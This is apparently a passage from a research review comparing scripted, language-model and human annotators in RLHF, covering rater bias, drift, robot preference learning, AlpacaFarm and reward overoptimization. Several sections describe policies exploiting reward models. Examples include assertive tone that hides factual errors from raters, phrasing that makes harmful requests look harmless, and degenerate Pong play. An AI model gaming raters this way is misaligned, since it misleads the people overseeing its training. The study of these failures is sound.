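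*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), an earlier study, found an even larger mismatch, though apparently with different people using each format. In it, 13 online workers scored answers from 1 to 7 and 13 compared them in pairs. The two formats gave the same result 41% of the time across 500 pairs. About 33% would match by chance, given how often each format produced ties and wins. Most mismatches were mild, with one format producing a tie and the other a winner in 45% of pairs. The formats picked opposite winners in 14%.

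The workers' explanations of their choices showed that they weighed qualities such as accuracy and density of information differently when scoring answers than when comparing them. The direction of this effect is unclear. Bansal and colleagues say that workers tended to give dense answers higher scores but to prefer accurate ones in comparisons. Yet in one of their worked examples, the workers who compared answers chose the dense one, and those who scored answers marked it down.

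The format also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small language model. Human evaluators then judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When they compared answers directly, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores by 5.3. When they scored answers separately, the advantage of training on comparisons disappeared. The gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the score-trained one, a difference too small to mean much. A developer who trains and evaluates in the same format could therefore mistake an effect of the format for better answers.

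Small changes in wording can affect ratings as much as the format does. PluriHarms includes three pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing in different words, and raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart in 17% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for essentially the same information. If a reward model learned such reactions, a policy could find the phrasing that raters consider harmless.

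The clearest evidence of an exploitable weakness concerns tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models answer either assertively or cautiously. Online workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each answer contained factual errors. The three researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

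| Instruction to the model | Answers that workers marked as containing factual errors | Answers that the researchers marked |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, but workers reported errors in them less than a third as often. A policy rewarded for avoiding reported errors would therefore learn to adopt the assertive tone, which came with more actual errors. The comparison is imperfect because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased. The models date from 2023, so the error rates are out of date, but the gap between the workers' marks and the researchers' reflects how the workers judged the answers.

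This weakness differs from a planted bonus for confidence, which under Wang and colleagues' formula would raise an assertive answer's score by the same amount whether it was right or wrong. In Hosking and colleagues' data, assertiveness also seems to hide errors, so it helps a wrong answer more than a right one. The workers reported errors in assertive answers at 9% of the researchers' rate, compared with 57% for cautious answers. A flat bonus would not reproduce this interaction, which is what rewards confident mistakes.

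Hosking and colleagues also looked for signs that training had already given models a preference for assertiveness. Llama 2, trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model that workers rated equally good. This is only a hint, because the two models' training differed in many other ways. Across all the answers, assertiveness scores correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, though good answers may simply sound more assertive.

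Human raters' judgment of one quality also affects their judgment of others. When the workers saw an answer that belonged to a different question, they marked more factual errors in it, although whether a statement is true doesn't depend on the question. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression and that it affects how they judge the details. A checklist can also influence the overall judgment. Overall scores from workers who had just looked for particular errors tracked those errors more closely than scores from workers who had seen no list.

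Raters' beliefs about the system they are training can also shift their preferences. For *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues recruited 259 people to compare clips of a simulated self-driving car. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Beforehand, some participants watched a video of the car driving well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the rest saw no video. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group. Those who had seen the crash favored the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving did (*p* = 0.015), though the effect was small.

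Neither group that watched a video differed significantly from the people who saw none, so the experiment shows only that opposite videos can lead people to different preferences. The analysis also used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. If the videos affected confidence as well as preferences, the groups are not strictly comparable. Even so, both groups judged the same clips, and their verdicts could differ without either group misperceiving anything. Someone who thinks the car is clumsy has good reason to discourage it from driving close to obstacles.

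### Change over time

Few studies follow people who rate AI output for long enough to see their standards change, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of labelling. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses the records of 2,571 online workers who each labelled 200 small pictures in one session. They were right 94.9% of the time, but some workers' accuracy changed considerably during the session. One worker improved over the first pictures, was nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. The paper picks out three workers because their drift was easy to see, so it doesn't establish how common such drift is.

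Agreement between human raters can fall a long way over several weeks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. They also became more likely to give the same label several times in a row, which could be a sign of inattention. They worked faster as time went on, but neither their speed nor the length of the tweet predicted disagreement.

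The best predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the three students had labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues connect the growing gaps with deadlines and exams. But students who labelled the same tweet in the same minute may have been sitting together, and although they couldn't see each other's labels in the software, they could have talked. If so, some of the decline reflects unusually high agreement at the start.

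A rater's standards can also change from one day to the next while staying steady within a session. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, had two people mark which examples they found annoying. Among comparable examples from 2026, one rater marked 5.6% as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in a second batch on another day, with no trend within either batch. Fatigue would have produced a gradual change. Like uniform strictness, a general rise in irritability would matter little in pairwise comparisons.

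Some human judgments are fairly stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people who compared the form and meaning of two responses saw some pairs again after a delay, with the order reversed. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. But judging whether two texts are alike is probably easier than deciding which is better, and a one-point shift can turn a slight preference into a tie.

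Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that strain shifts human raters' preferences. If it does, they would expect verdicts to drift within sessions and many raters' verdicts to move together when working conditions change. Stable verdicts, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions, would count against the hypothesis. Developers rarely record what researchers would need to detect such drift in preference data used for RLHF. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that public datasets often have timestamps but do not reliably identify the raters, and usually lack information on workload, breaks or what a rater had just read.

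In their illustrative example, even a modest shift could matter. Suppose strain makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a reassuring reply, and a fifth of all comparisons come from strained raters. The pooled preference for the reassuring reply then rises from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 to the reward gap. With a β of 5, a policy that initially gave the reassuring reply 20% of the time would end up giving it 31% of the time. Shared conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. In another of their examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and provide only as much information as 48 independent raters.

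There is even less evidence on how raters respond to a particular model over time. Metcalf and colleagues saw label quality fall late in the training of simulated robots, but studies of text raters seldom test whether people become more alert to a model's mistakes or start to trust it too readily. They also seldom test whether telling raters about their errors has a lasting effect. Both questions matter for exploitation because a policy tends to repeat whatever has earned high ratings.

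### What a simulated rater can reproduce

A fixed rule can imitate several of these properties by flipping verdicts at random, making more errors on close pairs, scoring everything harshly, or requiring the disclaimer that one psychiatrist wanted. It can also reproduce the effect of tone if the task has known right answers. Following Hosking and colleagues' figures, the script could miss 91% of the errors in assertive answers and 43% of those in cautious ones. For answers like the ones they tested, this would be more realistic than a flat bonus, but their data do not show what happens when a policy becomes far more assertive than that.

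Other properties call for a richer simulator, with a varied population or a memory of what each rater has experienced. To match PluriHarms, the raters with noisier verdicts would also have to be more permissive. Drift within a session is easy to add if someone has recorded it, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* does this by simulating raters from the accuracy curves of its three workers. For beliefs, Dandekar and colleagues propose a specific formula for the probability that a rater prefers clip 1 to clip 2:

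$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (G_1 - G_2)}}, \qquad G_i = \sum_t \gamma^t \, \mathrm{Adv}_{\text{belief}}(s_t, a_t)$$

This keeps the Bradley–Terry form but changes what the scores measure. Adv is the advantage of taking action *a* in situation *s* over the agent's usual behaviour, assuming the agent then acts as the rater expects. The factor γ gives later steps less weight, and α sets how consistently the rater picks the clip with the higher total.

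Dandekar and colleagues tried the formula on a small grid with cliffs, using an agent that sometimes moved at random. When half its moves were random, training on the preferences of a simulated rater who knew this gave an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for a rater who thought the agent never moved at random. An agent that never moved at random got 7.9 with a rater who knew this and 3.5 with one who expected half its moves to be random. Accurate beliefs usually gave the best results, but at 10% random moves the agent did better when the rater wrongly assumed it never moved at random. A simulated rater can therefore follow its beliefs faithfully and still train a worse policy, and randomly flipping its preferences would not reproduce this error.

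There is no accepted model of how people answer when they have no settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that a noise model with separate parameters for each rater and item could handle this. They agree that such models exist, but argue that meaningless answers need different treatment from answers that depend on wording. A policy can't learn anything from scores for a greeting if they are arbitrary, but it may learn to exploit them if they depend on some feature of the wording that researchers have overlooked.

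A scripted annotator gives a trick the same bonus the thousandth time as the first, but a human rater's response may change. The rater might notice the trick, which would cut the policy's reward just as it began to rely on the trick. The rater might also come to regard the trick as normal, which would let it spread. The available studies of raters don't show which is more common, and there is no accepted model of how raters adapt to a policy that is adapting to them.

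## Do scripted and human preferences train the same behaviour in simulated robots?

Researchers have compared scripted and human labels most directly on simulated robots, by training the same learning program on each and measuring how well the robot then moves. The task's reward formula, which scores movements from quantities such as speed and height, determines both the scripted labels and the trained robot's final score. A robot trained on human labels therefore scores lower whenever the raters' idea of good walking differs from the formula, even if theirs is better.

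### Human labels against an oracle

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues compared simulated robots trained on 700 human comparisons with ones trained on 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons from an error-free script. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as effective as scripted labels to equally effective. Results were similar for Atari games. On most of them, 5,500 human labels worked as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer scripted labels.

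We can't tell from lower efficiency what kind of error people made. By the formula for random flips, a script that reversed about 15% of its verdicts would also need twice as many comparisons. Christiano and colleagues suggest that contractors made mistakes and disagreed with each other. They also suggest that the contractors' uneven pace, which is unrelated to judgment, concentrated their labels on a narrow range of situations.

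Human labels did clearly better than scripted ones on Ant, a four-legged robot. Contractors were told to look first at whether the robot was standing upright, and to use its speed only as a tie-breaker. Their labels therefore rewarded an intermediate step that helped the robot learn to run, which researchers call reward shaping. The reward formula also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was apparently less useful. Raters also shaped the reward in the racing game Enduro, where a beginner rarely passes another car by chance. They gave credit for any progress towards passing one, and the resulting policy beat one trained directly on the game's score.

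These comparisons are rough. Each human result comes from a single training run, while the scripted results average three or five runs. One of the researchers also supplied the human labels for two of the eight robot tasks. Christiano and colleagues removed a penalty for large torques from the reward formulas because raters can't see torque in a video. That was sensible, but it brought the scripted labels closer to human judgment before the two were compared.

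A policy can also exploit a reward model trained on error-free labels. When the researchers collected all the scripted labels at the start of training, a policy playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which produced extremely long rallies. The labels covered only early play, and the policy exploited what the reward model had failed to learn.

### Adding flaws by formula

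For *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues turned the oracle into a family of flawed annotators. The probability of choosing clip 1 over clip 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\beta G_1}}{e^{\beta G_1} + e^{\beta G_2}}, \qquad G_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_{i,t}$$

where *r* is the task reward at step *t* of clip *i*, and *H* is the number of steps in a clip. β sets how reliably the better clip wins, and γ sets how much the earlier steps count. Three further settings cover mistakes, skipped pairs and ties.

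| Annotator | Rule | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total | β infinite, γ = 1 |
| Random | Picks according to the probability above | β = 1 |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of the clip | γ = 0.9 |
| Mistaken | Reverses the oracle's verdict with probability ε | ε = 0.1 |
| Skipping | Gives no verdict if both totals fall below a threshold | δ_skip > 0 |
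| Tying | Calls a tie if the totals differ by less than a threshold | δ_equal > 0 |

With γ at 0.9, a step 22 steps before the end counts about a tenth as much as the last one.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms often did badly when the annotator gave wrong labels, whether through mistakes or randomness. On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, the annotators that skipped pairs or called ties trained better policies than the perfectly accurate oracle did. The oracle picks a winner however small the difference, so some of its labels probably train the reward model on distinctions that don't matter.

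All of these annotators, like the scripted ones of Xue and colleagues, start from the true reward, so they won't prefer a robot's behaviour just because it looks like walking.

### Fifty votes on every pair

The most careful comparison with people is *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), in which Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips. They could choose either clip, call a tie or answer "cannot tell", and the majority answer became the label. In all, 2,033 people from 46 countries took part. Each policy learned from 1,000 labelled pairs, in ten rounds of 100. The last round came at step 190,000, and training continued to step 500,000 without new labels.

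Metcalf and colleagues report normalized returns, which divide the task reward earned by a policy trained from labels by the reward earned at the same point in training by a policy trained directly on the reward formula. A value of 1 means the two policies earned the same reward. The table gives averages over ten random seeds.

| Task | Labels | After one round | Steps 0–190,000 | Steps 190,000–500,000 |
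|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | Human | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Stand | Scripted | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Walk | Human | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Walk | Scripted | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Run | Human | 1.01 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Run | Scripted | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

The "after one round" column comes from a separate test and is the cleanest comparison, because people and the script labelled the same clips. In later rounds each policy produced its own clips, so people and the script were labelling different behaviour.

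Human labels did better than scripted ones in that first round on all three tasks. The robots were still flailing, and in many pairs neither behaviour was worth preferring. People often labelled these pairs as ties, which the script never did. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the advantage of human labels to these ties, which fits what Lee and colleagues found with the four-legged robot.

Policies trained on human and scripted labels then performed nearly equally well until step 190,000, when the labelling stopped and the policies trained on scripted labels began to perform better. The gap was very large on the standing task. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people could no longer guide the policy once its behaviour came close to the target, and that the reward models trained on human labels generalized poorly to such behaviour. One robot that people trained to walk learned to run instead,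 with both feet leaving the ground.

Individual carelessness can explain little of this. If each voter independently made the wrong choice 30% of the time, a majority of 50 would still be wrong on fewer than 1% of pairs. In the remaining cases, people either couldn't see the difference or judged it differently from the formula.

Any exploitation would also appear in the late phase, when the policy was training hard against a reward model that nobody was correcting. But Metcalf and colleagues tracked only the task reward, so their results don't show whether the standing policy kept gaining reward from the model's errors or stopped improving.

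### Why agreement did not predict performance

In the first round, the majority label from people matched the script's label on 75% of pairs for walking, 71% for standing and 58% for running. The policies differed most on walking (by 0.18), where agreement was highest, and least on running (by 0.05), where it was lowest.

Part of the reason is that the matching rate counts every mismatch equally. If the script scores one clip slightly higher and people rate the two as equal, that counts as a full disagreement, even though the choice hardly matters. But a few mismatches can do a lot of damage if they all concern behaviour the policy is about to adopt, as with the raters who couldn't check long calculations.

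Agreement among the human raters was no better a guide. Corrected for chance, it rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, just before their policies fell behind. This rise doesn't fit well with the explanation that the clips had become hard to judge, and Metcalf and colleagues suggest elsewhere that it reflects easier comparisons. A shared human standard that differed from the formula would produce both high agreement and low returns. But human labels matched scripted ones slightly more often in the later rounds for standing and running. If people had a different standard, it may have mattered mainly for behaviour that appeared after the labelling ended.

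Keeping only the pairs on which people agreed most did not help either. After one round, policies trained on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement scored 0.55 on standing and 0.56 on walking, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for 100 pairs chosen at random. On running they scored 1.08 against 1.01, but that difference is within the usual variation between runs. The 100 pairs with the lowest agreement did worst on every task. High-agreement pairs are probably the obvious ones, so the reward model learns little from them about close calls.

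### What people see and the formula leaves out

Some disagreements between people and the script arise because the script's formula leaves out things people can see. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) labelled clips of a four-legged robot finding its way through a maze. They could see which way the robot was heading, which the script could not take into account. In one pair, the script picked the clip in which the robot was nearer the goal, although it had flipped over. In another pair, with a two-legged robot, the script's choice did not account for a fall.

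Under their instructions, the human labellers had to mark down a maze robot that had fallen or was moving away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the other robot. As on the Ant task, the human labels contained information that the reward formula lacked, so it would be odd to call their disagreement with the formula human error.

Kim and colleagues then trained policies on fixed recordings, using both scripted and human labels and three reward model designs. A simple network scores each moment separately, while a recurrent network also uses what happened earlier in the clip. The Preference Transformer does this too, and learns which moments to weight most heavily. Maze and locomotion scores are scaled so that 100 is expert performance, and robot arm scores are percentage success rates.

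| Tasks | Labels | Simple network | Recurrent network | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Scripted | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| Maze | Human | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Locomotion | Scripted | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| Locomotion | Human | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm | Scripted | 77 | 73 | 78 |
| Robot arm | Human | 73 | 69 | 75 |

The two older designs did worse with human labels than with scripted ones on all three groups of tasks, while the Preference Transformer lost little or even gained. This suggests that human labels seem weaker partly because of the reward model. A simple network can easily imitate a script that adds up rewards moment by moment, because it works in the same way, but it has more trouble imitating a person who reacts to a fall or a change of direction.

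On locomotion, a researcher would choose the recurrent network based on the scripted labels and the Preference Transformer based on the human ones. This disagreement depends on one set of recordings of a hopping robot, where scores varied by about 30 points or more between runs. Without that set, the Preference Transformer leads by about eight points with scripted labels and seven with human ones.

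The maze results also need some caution. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) left out the maze because they had found what they call a crucial bug in its software. On other tasks, they combined the Preference Transformer with two different algorithms for training the policy. Human and scripted labels gave similar results with one algorithm, but with the other, performance dropped sharply when the labels came from the script, the reverse of what Kim and colleagues had seen with the older reward models. An and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of label are not interchangeable. Their results also suggest that neither kind is better in general, since the advantage can depend on the training algorithm.

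### Comparisons from 2026

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts from only ten labelled pairs and uses a pretrained video model to guess labels for thousands more. The experiments used scripted labels for every simulated task except one, in which a hopping robot learned from recordings of a half-trained policy. Luu and colleagues report in a footnote that scripted labels remained ineffective for this task across the existing methods, even in large quantities, so they switched to human labels that Kim and colleagues had collected.

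Yet in Kim and colleagues' experiments, scripted labels had outperformed human ones on the same dataset with all three reward models, by 63 to 12, 72 to 58 and 94 to 85. Both groups used the same algorithm to train the policy, so the reversal presumably comes from details of the reward model or its training. A failure with one kind of label may therefore be weak evidence about the labels themselves.

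The eight-person study by Kharyal and colleagues is more encouraging for people who develop learning methods. Policies trained on human ratings did only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ones, and the study's method beat an older rating-based method with both kinds of ratings. With human ratings, the average returns on the hopping robot were 1,410 for the study's method and 724 for the older one. Simulated ratings were therefore a correct guide to which method would work better with people, which is often all that developers need to know.

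Kharyal and colleagues also explain why their method tolerates inconsistent raters. It compares the rank that the reward model predicts for a clip, *R̂*, with the grade that a person gave, *c*. If grades vary around an average μ, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{R} - c)^2\right] = (\hat{R} - \mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(c)$$

Training can reduce only the first term, so the predicted rank moves towards the average grade. The method therefore recovers the right order as long as better clips receive higher grades on average. As with pairwise comparisons, averaging removes random scatter but not a shared bias. The derivation does not account for how noisy grades affect which clips the method samples for training.

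The study's conditions favoured such a result. Participants were given guidance on what good movement looked like and could skip any clip they were unsure about. They also rated fixed recordings, so they never judged a policy that had changed its behaviour in response to their weaknesses.

The choice of participants also matters. Muslimani and Taylor's survey showed that studies often use no outside participants, and in *Preference Transformer*, Kim and colleagues provided the human labels themselves. They argue that control tasks need expert judges and that crowd workers' labels can be noisy. But researchers who know the reward formula may well judge more like the script than an ordinary rater would. If so, such studies understate the difference between scripted and human preferences.

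### The missing test of planted biases

Most of these experiments compare people with a script that applies the formula without error, so they can show how much performance changes when human judgment replaces the script. They can't show whether a script with a planted bias, such as a bonus for a certain posture, trains the same policy as people who have that bias. Lee and colleagues built flawed scripts but had no human raters to compare them with, and Metcalf and colleagues compared their thousands of raters only with an error-free script.

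The standing task would be a good place to try this. Researchers could show people clips from late in training and measure which postures they overrate. They could then write a script that makes the same error, train a new policy on its labels for the full 500,000 steps, and check whether the robot ends up in the same posture as the one trained by people. Matching the human return of 0.61 would not be enough, because a script that flipped labels at random might reach the same return with a robot that falls over more often.

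## How closely do language-model annotators reproduce human preferences?

Chatbot replies have no reward formula like those for simulated robots, so researchers who want cheap feedback on text usually use language-model annotators. To compare these annotators' errors with people's, researchers have to give both groups the same replies to judge.

A language-model annotator can resemble human raters in some respects and not in others. It may choose the same answers on individual items, or contradict itself and other annotators about as often as people do. It may share people's stylistic biases, such as a preference for long answers. It may rank training methods as human raters would. A policy trained on its feedback may also improve and then deteriorate much as one trained on human feedback does. Conclusions about exploitation depend most on this last similarity, which also takes the most resources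 to check because it requires training policies on both kinds of label.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) checked all five in *AlpacaFarm*. They simulated human feedback with OpenAI models that are now long out of date, and repeated much of the work with people.

### Agreement, variability and style

The people and the simulator compared pairs of answers to the same 10,000 instructions. The answers came from LLaMA 7B, a small open model that the researchers had trained on 10,000 demonstrations. They chose 16 of 34 online workers as human raters, and each of the 16 had agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of a set of test questions. They later dropped a worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. This screening removes careless raters, but it can also remove people with unusual tastes, which would make the remaining group easier to imitate.

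The simulator was a pool of 13 annotators, made from different prompts for GPT-4, ChatGPT and the older model Davinci003. One prompt told the model to prefer long answers, and another told it to prefer short ones. When the pool supplied training labels, the researchers flipped 25% of its verdicts at random. They left the flips out when evaluating finished policies, since uniform flips don't change which policy wins on average. For comparison, they used a single GPT-4 prompt, set to always give the same verdict on the same pair of answers.

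On individual items, the pool without flips agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time. A fourth person agreed with that majority 66% of the time, and the best single GPT-4 prompt did so 68% of the time. These figures are close, but even the fourth person's agreement was only 16 points above the 50% expected by chance, so an annotator could reach 65% and still have quite different preferences from people.

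To look for such differences, Dubois and colleagues compared the majority vote of four simulated annotators with that of four people. The two votes differed on 38% of pairs, which they describe as low. They set the figure for people to zero by definition, but two groups of four people would also disagree on some pairs. If all pairs were equally hard, the 66% agreement between individuals and majorities would imply that two such groups differ on about 28% of pairs. If people were unanimous on some pairs and guessed on the rest, the groups would differ on about 34%. The simulated pool's own preferences therefore probably added between 4 and 10 percentage points of disagreement. That is modest, but the total doesn't show whether the extra disagreements concern one kind of answer, which a policy could exploit.

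Human variability was harder to match. A person's verdict differed from the majority of three others on 35% of pairs. The rate was 26% for the pool, 43% for the pool with flips and 10% for the single GPT-4 prompt. People were therefore more variable than the pool without flips, but less variable than the pool with them. Assuming again that all pairs are equally hard, flipping about 11% of verdicts would have matched the human rate.

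People and the simulated annotators had similar stylistic biases. People chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%. When only one answer contained a list, people chose it 69% of the time and the simulated annotators 63%.

### Ranking training methods

The researchers then trained policies with several methods, once on simulated labels and once on human ones. They measured each policy's win rate, the share of 805 instructions on which evaluators preferred its answer to one from Davinci003. The simulated pool evaluated the policies trained on simulated labels, and people evaluated those trained on human labels.

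| System | Simulated labels and evaluation | Human labels and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 answers, chosen by the reward model | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Further training on answers chosen that way | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| 52,000 demonstrations, no preference labels | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| 10,000 demonstrations, no preference labels | 36.7% | 44.3% |
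| Further training on the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The rankings based on human and language-model preferences had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the same order, when they included models that the researchers did not train, such as GPT-4. Without those models, the correlation was 0.94. The second figure is the better test because the models trained elsewhere are the same in both rankings and only their evaluators differ. However, it is based on six systems, two of which did not use preference labels. The four methods that did were ranked in the same order with both kinds of label, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

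This is reasonable evidence that a simulator can help choose between very different methods. It was less useful for choosing their settings, since the best penalty for moving away from the starting model was ten times as large with human labels as with simulated ones.

The two sets of evaluators also disagreed about ChatGPT. Simulated annotators gave it a win rate of 61.4%, well above that of the PPO policy trained in simulation. People gave it 52.9%, slightly below the PPO policy trained on human labels, although that policy was a much weaker model. Dubois and colleagues suspect that length was responsible. They had told ChatGPT to keep its answers short, and its answers averaged 333 characters. The PPO policy's averaged 683, up from 278 for the model it started from.

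People may therefore have rewarded the policy partly for writing more. The researchers say that the policy still made things up and that they could not tell whether its knowledge or accuracy had improved. When asked who made Berlin, the policy trained on human labels described Otto von Bismarck as the city's mayor, and the one trained on simulated labels wrote that the city had a Roman past as "Berlinium". Without a measure of accuracy across all the answers, we can't tell from these examples how much of the gain in win rate came from exploitation.

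### Overoptimization, with and without noise

With human labels and human evaluation, win rates rose and then fell as optimization continued, while the reward model's scores kept rising. The noisy pool reproduced this overoptimization, but the single GPT-4 prompt did not. When GPT-4 supplied both the labels and the evaluation, more optimization never seemed to hurt. Picking the best of 1,024 answers also looked much better than PPO, although human raters ranked PPO higher.

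Dubois and colleagues also tested whether the random flips or the variety of annotators caused overoptimization. They trained reward models on four kinds of label and used each model to choose the best of a growing number of answers. Without flips, neither the single GPT-4 prompt nor the pool of 13 annotators led to overoptimization. Adding flips to the single prompt's labels seemed to be enough to produce it, though the effect was strongest with both flips and the pool.

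This result is less independent than it seems, because the researchers chose the flip rate partly to produce it. They tried 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and picked 25% because it was the lowest rate that caused overoptimization. A rate of about 11% would have matched human variability, but even 17.5% did not cause overoptimization. Real raters' errors are unlikely to be spread evenly over all pairs, so human labels may do more damage than the same amount of random noise.

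Random flips don't reverse a preference on average, but 10,000 comparisons are too few for a reward model to average them all out. Some answers get scores that are too high by chance, and a search through 1,024 answers tends to find them. The evaluators don't share these errors, so they mark the chosen answers down. In this experiment the policy exploits the reward model without needing to fool anyone who reads its answers, so reproducing the rise and fall in win rates is weak evidence that a simulator has the same exploitable biases as people.

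The policies also changed differently late in training, although both passed their peak. With human labels, the average PPO answer shrank from 683 characters after 40 steps to 624 after 80 and 496 after 200. With simulated labels, it grew from 637 characters after 20 steps to 863 after 80. The different penalties may explain this, because the policy trained in simulation was freer to move away from the starting model.

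### Why the more faithful simulator trained a worse policy

Dubois and colleagues also asked people to judge policies trained on artificial labels. The policy trained on the noisy pool's labels had a win rate of 43%, about the same as the 44% of the model it started from. The policy trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt reached 50%, even though the noisy pool behaved more like people. The policy trained on human labels reached 55%.

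Noise may be a simple explanation. With a quarter of the labels flipped, 10,000 comparisons are only about as informative as 2,500 clean ones. The flips imitated people's inconsistency but added no information about their preferences, and the reward model got worse. Human labels were also inconsistent, but they came from the same group of people who judged the finished policies, so they contained information about that group's tastes that GPT-4 lacked.

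The researchers recommend the noisy pool for comparing training methods and a single consistent annotator for training a model that people will use. Neither is clearly suitable for studying exploitation, because the consistent annotator hides one way in which training fails, and the pool reproduces that failure with errors that favor no particular kind of answer.

The validation also covered only simple instructions with no follow-up questions, one small starting model and a small group of crowdworkers. The simulator relied on a model much more powerful than the policy, and developers training the strongest models don't have a more powerful model to use. Dubois and colleagues found that the simulated annotators favored whichever answer came first and answers from their own underlying model, and warned that they may have missed other biases.

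### A reward model in place of people

The best-known measurements of overoptimization come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which replaced human annotators entirely with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters because buying enough human labels would have cost too much. The gold model scored both answers in each of 100,000 pairs, and the answer with the higher score always won. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized policies against them and scored the results with the gold model.

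The gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described it as a function of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The first formula is for picking the best of *n* answers and the second is for reinforcement learning. The values of α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and β sets how quickly the gains diminish. With best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The KL divergence for best-of-*n* is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly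 predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The gold model was perfectly consistent, yet overoptimization still occurred. Noise is only one cause of a poor reward model, so this need not conflict with the result for the single GPT-4 prompt in *AlpacaFarm*. Gao and colleagues' reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and overoptimization affected the larger ones less. Those in *AlpacaFarm* had about 7 billion and were used to search through at most 1,024 answers. The policies trained on GPT-4's labels may not have reached the point where more optimization would hurt.

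Gao and colleagues did not check their curves against human labels and left validation of the artificial setting to future work. They worried that their results might not carry over because reward models resemble one another. If the small reward model and the gold model share an error, a policy can exploit it without lowering the gold score. They also left out a second source of overoptimization, the gap between human reward and true reward. Since the gold model defines the right answer, this design can't show a policy exploiting the rater.

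The closest comparison with people is the part of *AlpacaFarm* in which people supplied both the labels and the evaluation. It confirms that win rates can rise and then fall in that setting. But Dubois and colleagues did not fit Gao and colleagues' formulas to those results, so they give no values of α and β for human feedback.

Most later studies have also used a gold model in place of human raters. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the models trained on its labels, because human preferences are too complex for any finite network to capture. A larger gold model reproduces this difference in complexity, but it may not reproduce how human preferences differ in kind from a model's. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also used a gold model to measure overoptimization, and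 found that repeated rounds of training reduced it, with little further gain after three rounds.

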